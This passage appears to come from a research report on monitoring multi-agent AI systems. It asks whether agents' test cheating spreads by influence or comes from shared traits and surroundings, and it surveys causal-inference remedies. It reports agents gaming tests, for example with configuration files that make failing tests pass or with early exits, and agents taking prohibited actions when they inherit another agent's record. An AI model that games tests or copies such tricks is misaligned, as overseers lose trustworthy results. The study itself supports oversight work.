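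One of the small models had learned to add a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. After seeing three to ten of that model's submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 used such a trick in 52% to 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. A second small model stopped the tests early with an exit command, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied that trick only 15% to 19% of the time. Claude may have copied the first trick more often because a configuration file resembles ordinary test setup, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the problem.

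An agent that rarely copies a trick isn't necessarily honest, since Hu and colleagues point out that it may have failed to recognise the trick or been unable to use it. When they gave agents error messages and let them try again, GPT-5.5 was less reliable than its first attempts suggested. In episodes where its first attempt failed, it went on to use a trick 14.5% of the time with three examples of the configuration file and 24.9% of the time with ten. Inability is a poor explanation for Claude Opus 5.5's low rate of copying in Vaid's experiments, since it identified the faulty test every time. The two studies used different model versions, tasks and tricks, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a fixed ranking of companies.

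The kind of contact can change which of two models is more likely to pick up a neighbour's misbehaviour. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the configuration trick from example code, but adopted it on 16% of problems when the same small model wrote it a plan to follow. Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied the trick from code, but adopted it on only 6% of problems when given such a plan. A detector that spreads suspicion equally along shared files and delegated tasks would therefore be wrong about both models.

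Hu and colleagues also worked out when a trick grows more common as work passes down a chain of agents. Suppose that each agent sees *k* passing submissions from the agents before it. Let *θ* be the probability that it uses the trick when exactly one of them contains it, and *u* the probability that it passes when none does. While the trick is rare, each step multiplies its share of passing submissions by about

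*R* = *kθ* / *u*

The trick spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. With five examples, a 10% chance of adoption and a 40% chance of passing honestly, *R* is 1.25. If agents pass honestly 80% of the time, *R* falls to 0.63, because honest solutions displace the trick. A neighbour's hack is therefore likely to be copied more often on hard problems, where few honest solutions pass.

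Even when a neighbour's misbehaviour influences an agent, it can be almost useless as evidence about that agent if the monitor does not know which model each agent runs. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) randomly assigned each of 420 three-agent teams a scripted teammate that admitted to cheating, reported the fault honestly or said nothing. Across seven models, 66.2% of agents cheated with the cheating teammate, 55.7% with the honest one and 62.9% with the silent one. Comparing the cheating teammate with the silent one gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08.

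That average includes a strong effect on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of its agents, 78% cheated with the silent teammate and 98% with the cheating one. The likelihood ratio is about 8, but this estimate rests on the only DeepSeek agent that stayed honest with a cheating teammate. The two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the teammate said, so a monitor could predict those agents' behaviour from the model alone and would gain no information from the neighbour.

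Timing explains some of the difference. The scripted teammate sent its message only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of the Sol agents had written code that passed the faulty test, and none of them read the message. The instructions may matter too. Ozer and colleagues told agents that they had failed three times and that passing every test meant acceptance. They forbade agents to modify the test file, but not to write code for particular inputs. Vaid forbade both practices and found that Sol agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

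The Claude agents often reported a teammate's cheating instead of joining in. They mentioned it in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user, compared with 20% at most for any other model. They were linked to a cheater as witnesses, much like agent C in the invoice example.

Contact with a misbehaving agent can be much stronger evidence when an agent inherits the culprit's unfinished work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 simulated workplace tasks, in areas such as finance and medical communication. Agents running four models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When they had to continue a record in which another agent was about to take that action, they took it in 40% to 95%. Some would have done so without the record if asked directly. Inheriting the record added only five percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B,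 which obeyed 90% of direct requests for the same harm, but 45 points for one DeepSeek model.

Whether an agent did harm depended heavily on how much of the record it received. The DeepSeek agents did no harm in 60 trials with a shortened record, though many stalled. When the record ended with the prohibited action ready to carry out, they did harm in 85% of trials. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so these rates are rough. They still suggest that a monitor needs to know more than whether an agent received work from a misbehaving one.

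A neighbour's misconduct can even be evidence of an agent's innocence if the agent has heard that the neighbour was punished. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants that had to follow an environmental rule. Hearing that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models. Hearing that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% when enforcement was weak. For Grok, the likelihood ratio would be above 1 if the peer escaped and below 1 if it was fined.

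### Past exposure and later conduct

Vaid's networks do not show whether an agent that saw a cheat last week is more likely to cheat today, because each agent worked on only one problem. None of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem was a cheat, but the agents that made them had not seen the cheating on the first. The result does show that a planted cheat can fail to spread at all on a different task. A monitor that flagged the neighbours of the planted cheaters on that second problem would have been wrong about every one.

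Vaid tested this directly by giving agents two problems in one conversation. The first came with a record that either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, and the second always came with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. If half of a population had seen such a cheat, agents that cheated would be about 2.2 times as likely to have seen one as agents that didn't (the likelihood ratio). Exposure is therefore evidence of cheating, but flagging every exposed agent would still be wrong 30% of the time.

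The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. 39% cheated when the notes came from an agent that had seen the cheat, compared with 32% when they came from one that had not. The effect seems to depend on how much of the earlier conversation the agent still has. A monitor that ties past contacts to an account name or job title, and keeps them after the operator has replaced the agent or cleared its memory, would hold the new agent responsible for something it never saw.

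## Why linked agents behave alike: influence, homophily and shared surroundings

Vaid's experiments randomly chose which agents saw a cheat, so they could show that agents copy cheats. The monitor of a working system usually has only a log in which linked agents misbehave together, and several different processes could have produced that log.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) introduces these processes with a question parents ask: if Ian's friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would Ian jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. This is influence, or contagion, where one jump causes the other. Ian and Joey might instead have become friends because they both love thrills, which also leads them to jump off bridges. This is homophily, the tendency of similar people (or agents) to become linked.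 Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. Their shared surroundings would then make them both jump, even if they had never met.

We can test for influence by imagining that someone stops Joey from jumping. Ian would then be less likely to jump if he was following Joey's example, but he would jump anyway if his reason was a love of thrills or a collapsing bridge.

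Shalizi and Thomas divide homophily further, by whether an observer can record the trait behind it. The two friends may have met through a thrill-seeking club with a public membership list, in which case an observer can take membership into account. The homophily is latent if they instead met because they both like roller coasters, owing to a temperament that nobody has measured. Latent homophily causes most of the problems discussed below.

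### Copied messages, grouped copies and broken tasks

Among AI agents, influence often takes the form of copying. On the German wiki, OpenAI agents passed test answers to one another and needed a common way of writing them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compared each agent's wording with the wording already on the page it was editing. When agents chose between two forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test, the probability of an agent using either form was close to that form's share on the page.

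De Marzo and colleagues attribute some of the similarity to the model's own habit, because agents that could see only "confirmed" in lower case still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. Agents departed less often from names coined on the wiki, and only 5% wrote "R4" when the page showed only "#4". An agent is unlikely to use a coined name it has never seen, so a shared coinage is better evidence of contact than shared capitalisation. But the log records only what was on the page, which an agent may not have read.

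Homophily arises when an operator puts copies of one model on the same team, or when agents choose contacts that resemble them. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents. When forming links, agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one. The similarity between linked agents then grew about sixfold in a year, which Hashemi and Macy regard as consistent with influence.

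Growing similarity is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a trait that brought two agents together can take time to affect their behavior. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries forced both to give up running. Pat soon gains weight, and months later, so does Lee. An observer unaware of the injuries might conclude that Pat's weight gain caused Lee's.

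Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) analysed data from the same platform more cautiously in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*. They scored how masculine or feminine each agent's language was each week and found that agents both followed similar agents and became more like those they followed. Their estimate of influence accounts for lasting differences between agents and for events that affected every agent in a given week. It could still be wrong if an agent's traits changed during the year or if an event affected only some groups.

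An analyst can also build homophily into the graph. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. One of its graphs joined any two agents that had posted in the same forum, which gave about 32 million edges between 10,191 agents. Among the 100 best-connected agents, 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano formed an almost complete cluster. They posted in the same few forums because they were promoting the same thing, and the edges between them reflected only that shared purpose. The cluster would look the same whether one person ran all 14 accounts or each account had recruited the next.

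Agents in shared surroundings can behave alike without any contact. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggests that cheating was more common in the second set because the model could see the code that computed its score. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents in Vaid's teams cheated, although the shared record was still empty. A graph of these teams would link many cheating agents to cheating teammates, though no agent had yet seen another's work.

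In discussing the incidents of 2026, Anderson makes a related distinction between two ways misbehaviour can reach many agents. In agent-agent spread, ideas or behaviours pass from one agent to another. In environment-agent spread, something in a place that many agents use, such as a company's code repository, makes each of them misbehave separately.

The distinction can be hard to apply, because agents create much of one another's environment. If one agent leaves a false entry in a shared file and ten others rely on it, the error reaches them through their surroundings. This is still influence, because stopping the first agent would have spared the other ten. Ogburn points out that homophily and shared surroundings can also overlap, as when people become friends because they live in the same neighbourhood. Similarly, in July 2026, impossible exercises gave agents a reason to cheat and also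 led many of them to the same message board.

### Agents that act alike without contact

Copies of a model can act alike without communicating. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four copies to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. A group did best if about a third of its members took part. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the decision.

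When all four copies received the same identifier, 91% of the groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the copies had chosen independently at the same average rates, 19% and 22% of the groups would have been unanimous. Both models tended to take part when the identifier fell in the lowest third of its possible range, so the same number led to the same decision. When each copy received its own random identifier, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently.

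Running the same model on the same prompt did not by itself produce this unanimity. When Ezaki and colleagues removed the identifiers, 39% of the Sol groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance. The effect required both a shared rule and a shared number to apply it to. Even when the prompt told each agent to choose at random and independently of the others, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

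Identifiers can make agents behave alike even when each agent has a different one. Many computer systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation, and the copies read identifiers created in the same millisecond as similarly low numbers. Sol agents with such identifiers took part 95% of the time instead of 33%. A monitor that saw this might suspect a secret agreement, and there were no messages between the agents to explain it.

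Different models can also behave alike. Given the same identifiers, Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Studies have also found similarities in models' ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

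Models from different developers can also behave alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between the two models.

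These studies show that an identical error in two agents' work is poor evidence that one copied the other. But a mistake about Colombian law isn't misbehaviour, and none of the studies shows how often separate agents would cheat or steal in the same way.

Even when two agents agree after a conversation, each may have moved towards the view that their model already favoured. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had models discuss 12 questions, on subjects from climate change to music. The agents' opinions tended to converge quickly, partly because of the interaction and partly because of the model's default opinion on the topic and its tendency to agree with whatever statement it was given.

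### A network with no influence

Suppose 10,000 agents each have one neighbour. Half have broken tasks, which they can pass only by cheating, and 60% of these agents cheat. The other half have sound tasks, and 2% of them cheat. Each agent's neighbour has the same kind of task but doesn't influence whether the agent cheats.

| Agent's task | Its neighbour | Agents | Agents that cheat | Share that cheat |
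|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Cheats | 3,000 | 1,800 | 60% |
| Broken | Does not cheat | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Sound | Cheats | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Sound | Does not cheat | 4,900 | 98 | 2% |

A monitor that doesn't know the tasks can only observe each agent's neighbour. Of the 3,100 agents with a cheating neighbour, 1,802 (58%) cheat, compared with 1,298 (19%) of the 6,900 with an honest neighbour. As evidence that an agent cheats, a cheating neighbour therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3, although no agent has affected another.

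The neighbour's conduct helps the monitor guess whether the agent's task is broken. About 97% of the agents with a cheating neighbour have a broken task, compared with 29% of the rest. Once the monitor knows whether the task is broken, the neighbour's conduct adds no information, because whatever the neighbour does, an agent cheats 60% of the time if its task is broken and 2% of the time if its task is sound.

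### Why the log cannot reveal the cause

Shalizi and Thomas prove that if some unrecorded trait affects both whom people link to and what they do, no amount of data on links and behaviour can show how much of the resemblance between linked people is due to influence.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Xᵢ* | Traits of *i* that the data leave out | Whether *i*'s task is broken |
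| *Zᵢ* | Traits of *i* that the data include | *i*'s job title |
| *Aᵢⱼ* | 1 if *i* has a tie to *j*, otherwise 0 | Whether *i* reads *j*'s work |
| *Yᵢ(t)* | What *i* does at time *t* | Whether *i* cheats in round *t* |

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here *Xᵢ* has an arrow to everything that *i* does, *Xⱼ* has an arrow to everything that *j* does, and both have arrows to the tie *Aᵢⱼ* because similar agents tend to link. What an agent does in one round also affects what it does in the next. Any influence of *j* on *i* is an arrow from *Yⱼ(t−1)* to *Yᵢ(t)*, which can operate only when *i* has a tie to *j*.

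Now remove the arrow for influence. A path still connects the neighbour's earlier conduct to the agent's later conduct:

*Yⱼ(t−1)* ← *Xⱼ* → *Aᵢⱼ* ← *Xᵢ* → *Yᵢ(t)*

Two arrows meet at the tie, which makes the tie a collider, a common effect of two causes. A path through a collider carries no information until someone takes the collider into account. If a monitor draws two of the 10,000 agents at random, learning that one has a broken task doesn't help it predict whether the other does. Studying neighbours opens the path because it limits the monitor to pairs with a tie, and within those pairs one agent's task helps predict the other's.

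The neighbour's earlier cheating is then evidence about the neighbour's task, which is evidence about the agent's task, which in turn affects whether the agent cheats. The two agents' behaviour will therefore be correlated even if neither influences the other.

A quantity is identifiable if any two processes that differ in it would also produce different data. Influence is not identifiable, as the broken tasks illustrate, because a second network in which all tasks are alike could produce the same data. Suppose that, in the second network's pairs of neighbours where one agent acts before the other, 31% of the agents that act first cheat. Those that act second cheat 58% of the time after a cheat and 19% of the time otherwise, purely because of what they saw. In both networks, both agents cheat in 18% of pairs, only the first cheats in 13%, only the second in another 13%, and neither in 56%.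 Influence raises the probability of cheating by 39 percentage points in the second network and not at all in the first, yet even a million such pairs would not be enough to tell the networks apart.

A monitor cannot separate influence from shared surroundings just by watching which initially honest agents later cheat. Suppose that the agents with broken and sound tasks work for two rounds, each time deciding afresh whether to cheat, at the same rates as before. Among agents that were honest in the first round, 56% of those whose neighbour cheated then cheat in the second, compared with 10% of those whose neighbour was honest. This gap looks like contagion, but it arises without any influence, because an honest first round is only weak evidence that an agent's task is sound.

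Shalizi and Thomas show that the path also stays open if the observer adds a third person, lets ties change over time, takes the recorded traits *Z* into account or assumes that all the relationships are linear. It closes only if the data include whatever part of *X* affects the ties, or whatever part affects conduct. An operator of AI agents may be better placed than a sociologist to close the path, because the operator often knows each agent's model, instructions and task. Influence may still be real and strong, but the proof shows that these data cannot establish it.

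### One-way friendships

Before Shalizi and Thomas published their proof, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had proposed a way to separate influence from homophily and shared surroundings. In 2007 they argued that obesity spreads between friends, using data in which people named their friends. Sometimes one person, say Ian, named a friend, Joey, who did not name him back. Christakis and Fowler reasoned that similarity is mutual and that a change in surroundings, such as a new fast-food restaurant, would affect both friends alike. So if Joey's weight predicted Ian's later weight better than Ian's predicted Joey's, the likely reason was that people follow the friends they look up to.

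The argument is also tempting for AI agents because many of their edges run one way. Agent A can read agent B's files even if B never reads anything of A's.

People who choose friends for their similarity do not always choose each other. In another of Ogburn's stories, Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee belongs to a support group for injured runners and names only Lou, who has exactly the same injury and so is a closer match than Pat. Lee's weight may therefore track Lou's more closely than it tracks Pat's, even though none of them influences the others.

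Shalizi and Thomas built a simulation to test the argument. They gave each of 400 people a hidden trait *X*, a random number between 0 and 1, and made people with similar values more likely to know each other. Each person then named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring those with a trait near the middle of the range. Each person's outcome started at (*X* − 0.5)³ plus a little noise and rose by 0.4*X* plus noise at each of two later steps, with no influence from anyone else's outcome.

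They then predicted each person's final outcome from that person's own previous outcome, the earlier outcome of the friend that person had named, and the earlier outcomes of the people who had named that person. The argument implies that, without influence, the difference between the effect of the named friend and the effect of the people doing the naming should be centred on zero. The difference was positive in about 77% of 5,000 runs, so the usual statistical test could easily have reported influence where there was none.

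The simulation does not fully match what we would expect from imitation. In 4,010 of the runs, the estimated effect of the named friend was negative, as if people did the opposite of what their friends did. But the argument relied on the difference in direction, which the simulation produced without influence.

Two features of the simulation produced this result. The people who were named differed systematically from those who named them, because everyone preferred friends near the middle of the hidden trait's range. The relationship between the hidden trait and the outcome also varied across that range. The first feature is likely to be common among AI agents, since those whose work others read are often orchestrators or agents that have been running longer. Shalizi and Thomas suggest that a very large difference might still be evidence of influence, if someone could work out how large a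 difference hidden traits alone can produce.

### The reflection problem

Some monitors may compare an agent with its whole group instead of with individual neighbours. The agent's behaviour may depend partly on its own circumstances and partly on the average behaviour of the group. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that, in general, data on behaviour cannot be used to determine how much depends on the group without strong assumptions. Shalizi and Thomas cite this problem as a forerunner of their own.

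The difficulty is that the group's average consists of its members' own behaviour. Let *a* be the rate at which agents in a team would cheat because of their own circumstances, *m* the team's average rate, and *b* the strength of the average's effect on each agent. Each agent then cheats at the rate *a* + *bm*. Since this is true of every agent, the average must satisfy

*m* = *a* + *bm*, and so *m* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

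If a team cheats at an average rate of 40%, its agents may have no effect on one another (*a* = 40%, *b* = 0). They may also be inclined to cheat only 20% of the time on their own but be strongly affected by the team (*a* = 20%, *b* = 0.5), which gives the same average because 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. The average depends on the members' behavior in both cases, so seeing the two change together doesn't show whether the team influences its members.

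If the operator split up the team so that every agent worked alone, cheating would stay at 40% in the first case and drop to 20% in the second.

Data on individual neighbours contain more information than a group average, but Shalizi and Thomas prove that they still don't separate influence from homophily when the homophily is latent.

### When a monitor needs only a prediction

An operator could object that the reason linked agents behave alike doesn't matter for monitoring, which only has to find misbehaving agents, not explain them. An agent's links can help predict its misbehavior even if they don't cause it.

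The objection is right as long as the monitor is looking for misbehaviour among the agents it learned the pattern from, or among others in the same conditions. In the network with broken tasks, an agent picked at random has a 31% chance of having cheated, compared with 58% for an agent with a cheating neighbour. A monitor with time to read only some of the logs should start with the agents that have cheating neighbours, whatever causes the pattern.

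Even then, the cause may predict cheating better than the neighbour does. Flagging every agent with a cheating neighbour would catch 1,802 of the 3,100 cheats (58% recall), while flagging every agent with a broken task would catch 3,000 (97% recall) with slightly higher precision. It would also spare the 100 agents that have a sound task and a cheating neighbour, 98 of which are innocent.

The operator needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy. Cutting every link in that network would leave the cheating rate at 31%, while repairing the tasks would lower it to 2%. Zhong and colleagues tested changes to the task setup, using impossible software repairs. Hiding the tests from the agents cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on ordinary repairs. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude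 Opus 4.1.

When agents influence one another, the operator can intervene in their communication. In Vaid's networks, warnings from the planted honest agents kept cheating on the first problem to 12% instead of 30%. If each agent cheats because its own task is broken, warning its neighbours would do little unless the warning included information about the task.

Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. This would address resemblance that comes from a shared model, but the results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest that it may help less than expected. With the same method that gave the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26, they found that two models from one family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. Some shared errors occur by chance. Two models that each accept a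 quarter of all false claims will both accept about 6% of them even if their errors are unrelated. A more accurate monitor may therefore help more than one that runs on an unrelated model.

An operator also needs to know the cause before it names one agent as the source of another's misbehaviour. In the two-round version of the example, 1,298 agents are honest in the first round while their neighbour cheats, and 722 of them cheat in the second. An investigator who blamed the neighbour in each of those 722 cases would be wrong every time. Some agents will always act before others, so the order of events can make one agent look like the source even when nothing has spread.

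Finally, a detector that relies on a correlation may fail when the agents or their links change. If the operator randomly reassigned the links, an agent with a cheating neighbour would be no more likely to cheat than any other, and the flags' precision would fall from 58% to 31%. If the operator repaired the tasks, precision would fall to 2%. Replacing the model can have a similar effect, since Vaid's luna and Claude agents responded so differently to an accepted cheat.

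Even a small change in how a task is presented may change how agents behave. When Ezaki and colleagues presented the shared number as a record's identifier instead of the agent's own, 59% of the Sol groups were unanimous and most Gemini agents stopped taking part. The detector that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find shared errors also lost much of its accuracy on new data. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement up to 82% of the time on the kind of data it had learned from, but only 64% to 66% of the time on datasets it had not seen, where guessing would achieve 50%.

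An operator that knows the cause can anticipate some of these failures. If cheating comes from broken tasks, rearranging the links changes what an operator can infer from an agent's neighbours but not how many agents cheat. It can change both if cheating comes from influence. On the first problem in Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference was real.

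## How influence can be separated from similarity

Shalizi and Thomas proved that a record of links and conduct is not enough to separate influence from similarity when a hidden trait affects both the links and the conduct. An operator can get the missing information by recording the hidden trait, finding other variables that reveal its effect, choosing at random what each agent sees, or running an agent again without its neighbour's message.

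### Comparing agents with the same traits

The simplest remedy is to compare only agents that share the trait. In the earlier network of broken and sound tasks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than other agents, but the gap disappeared among agents with the same kind of task.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, used this approach to study how a mobile service spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's messaging network. They used 46 facts about each user and the user's contacts, including location, type of phone and pages viewed, to estimate the user's probability of having a friend who had adopted the service. They then matched each user who had such a friend with one who had nearly the same probability but no such friend, and compared how many in each group adopted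 the service.

When Aral and colleagues paired users at random instead, those with an adopter friend seemed nine times as likely to adopt as those without one in the first two-week comparison. With matched pairs, they were only about three times as likely. Aral and colleagues conclude that earlier methods overstated influence in this network by 300% to 700%, and that influence explains at most 49.8% of adoptions by users with an adopter friend.

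The figure is an upper limit because friends may have seen the same advertisement or shared a taste that none of the 46 facts reflected. This holds only if the unrecorded causes make friends more alike. If an operator pairs careless agents with careful ones and doesn't record this, matching could understate influence.

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, checked such adjustments against an experiment. Facebook normally showed users the links their friends shared, but it withheld a small, random selection of these posts. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook withheld the post, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link, and tried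 to get the same result by adjustment.

| Adjustment for | Estimated ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% too high |
| Age and gender | About 22 | 231% too high |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% too high |
| The same, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% too high |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | Just under 10% too high |

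Adding past sharing from the same website removed 91% of the original error, and the full set of variables removed over 97%. But for websites that few users had shared before, even the full set helped little.

For AI agents, the model's name and the job title are probably the counterparts of age and gender. A closer match for past sharing is how often earlier agents with the same model, instructions and tools exploited a faulty test. The operator can also record the task, the remaining budget and the contents of the agent's memory. A new form of cheating has no history to adjust for, but that is when it is most important to find out whether the cheating is spreading. The operator could partly make up for the missing history by running copies of the agent alone on the same task.

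Operators also have the advantage that their own software often chooses the links. If an orchestrator forms teams using only the task and the model, recording both is enough to deal with homophily. Teammates may still behave alike because they share a faulty tool. An analyst can handle such shared surroundings by comparing only members of the same community. Ogburn considers this potentially a good solution where the communities are known and clearly defined, as an operator's teams usually are.

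Matching fails if no comparable agents went unexposed. If every agent with an impossible exercise finds the message board, the operator cannot tell what such agents would do without it. The operator also has to match agents on traits recorded before the exposure. If a neighbour's message makes an agent keep trying for longer, and this leads it to cheat, matching agents on how long they tried would hide part of the message's effect.

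Similar past behaviour also does not guarantee that two agents have the same hidden trait. An agent whose task becomes impossible only at the third stage may look like any other agent until then.

### Placebo tests and negative controls

An analyst who cannot record the hidden trait may still detect it by testing for influence where there should be none. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied the usual methods to between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents who had each named a friend. All three conditions appeared to spread between friends. A friend's height cannot make someone taller, so something other than influence must have produced that result. A positive result for obesity from the same methods is therefore much weaker evidence that obesity spreads, though it may still spread.

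A placebo test can also use a different neighbour. *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis* (Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of whether a wife's death makes her husband more likely to die. Spouses tend to be alike, so their deaths could be related even if neither affects the other. The study found a significant effect for the death of a current wife but not of an ex-wife, which suggests that similarity is not the whole explanation. This argument assumes that men resemble their ex-wives about as much as their current wives.

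Among agents, a message lost through a network fault could serve as the placebo. If agents cheat just as often when a cheating neighbour's message is lost as when it arrives, the message probably isn't what makes them cheat.

*Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) combines two placebos to estimate the size of the influence. A negative control outcome is a fact about the agent that depends on the hidden trait but that the neighbour's conduct cannot affect. A negative control exposure is a fact about the neighbour that is related to the hidden trait but affects neither the agent's conduct nor the negative control outcome.

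Suppose that the agents in the network of broken and sound tasks each run their tests once before any contact. This first run fails 90% of the time on a broken task and 30% of the time on a sound one. The monitor can see these results but does not know which tasks are broken. The agent's own first result is the control outcome, and its neighbour's first result is the control exposure. The monitor calculates four differences:

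| | Difference in the share of agents that | Between agents whose neighbour | Holding fixed | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Cheat | Cheated or did not | Neighbour's first result | 32.8 |
| *b* | Failed their own first run | Cheated or did not | Neighbour's first result | 33.9 |
| *c* | Cheat | Failed or passed its first run | Whether the neighbour cheated | 23.0 |
| *d* | Failed their own first run | Failed or passed its first run | Whether the neighbour cheated | 23.8 |

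If the effects are linear, the influence is

*a* − *b* × (*c* / *d*)

The difference *b* cannot come from influence, because the agents made their first runs before any contact. It measures how strongly the hidden trait links the agents' first results to their neighbours' cheating, and multiplying it by *c*/*d* converts it into a difference in cheating. Here the formula gives 32.8 − 33.9 × (23.0/23.8), which is zero apart from rounding. If a neighbour's cheat also raised every agent's probability of cheating by 10 points, *a* would be 42.8, the other differences would stay the same, and the formula would give 10.

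The method fails if a control can transmit influence. Since Vaid's agents were more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail, a neighbour's failed run is a valid control only if the agent cannot see it. The controls also have to vary enough to reflect the hidden trait. A pass-or-fail result can be a proxy for whether a task is broken or sound, but not for which of five kinds of task it is, unless further assumptions are made.

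Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen applied the method to 10,264 American students to test whether friends' grades affect a student's later grades. An ordinary regression suggested that one extra point in the friends' average, on a scale from 1 to 4, raised the student's own by 0.176 points, after adjusting for the student's earlier grades, school, family and many other characteristics. The estimate fell to 0.033 (95% confidence interval −0.063 to 0.129) when they used the student's earlier grades and the grades of friends' friends as controls. When they replaced the grades of friends' friends with friends' headaches, the estimate was 0.078, but the interval from −0.280 to 0.437 was wide enough to include the original estimate.

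Estimates are usually this uncertain unless there is a lot of data. In simulated networks of 500 people with four contacts each, the method's typical error was 65% of the true effect. It fell to 20% with 4,000 people, while ordinary regression's error was about 100% at either size.

### Randomising what agents see

If an operator chooses at random which agents see a message, it doesn't need to know the hidden trait, because the agents who see the message and those who don't will be alike on average. Vaid did this with cheats in a shared record, and Facebook did it by withholding posts. An operator could also withhold a random one in every hundred non-essential messages between agents, then compare what the intended recipients do with what agents do when their messages arrive.

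The results also give an upper bound on how many exposed agents would have acted the same way anyway. On Facebook, 0.130% of users shared a link after seeing a post of it, and 0.019% shared it without seeing the post. So at most 15% of those who shared after seeing the post would have shared without it, and the post made the difference for at least 85%. We cannot tell from the experiment which users these were.

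If an operator assigns teammates at random, agents no longer end up together because they are alike. But a cheating teammate may also run a different model or write more persuasive messages, so the experiment measures the effect of having that teammate rather than the effect of seeing it cheat. Teammates can also come to share a faulty tool after the assignment, which could make them misbehave in similar ways even if neither influenced the other.

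Influence can also reach the comparison group. An agent may learn a cheat from a third agent even though the operator withheld it, which makes the cheat's effect look smaller than it is.

Even a randomised experiment can seem more precise than it is, because linked agents do not provide independent observations. Ogburn gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If an operator tests 1,000 agents in teams of ten, and the conduct of any two teammates has a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size for the average rate of cheating is

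1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 357

An analysis that treats all 1,000 agents as independent would produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Running the agent again without the message

If an operator has saved an agent's state, it can test whether a neighbour's message influenced the agent, which it could not do with a person. It restores the agent to the moment before the message arrived, removes the message and lets the agent continue. A model's outputs are partly random, so the operator has to run many of these replays with the message and many without.

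Let *p₁* be the share of replays with the message in which the agent misbehaves, and *p₀* the share without it. The estimated effect of the message is *p₁* − *p₀*. With *K* independent replays of each kind, its standard error is approximately

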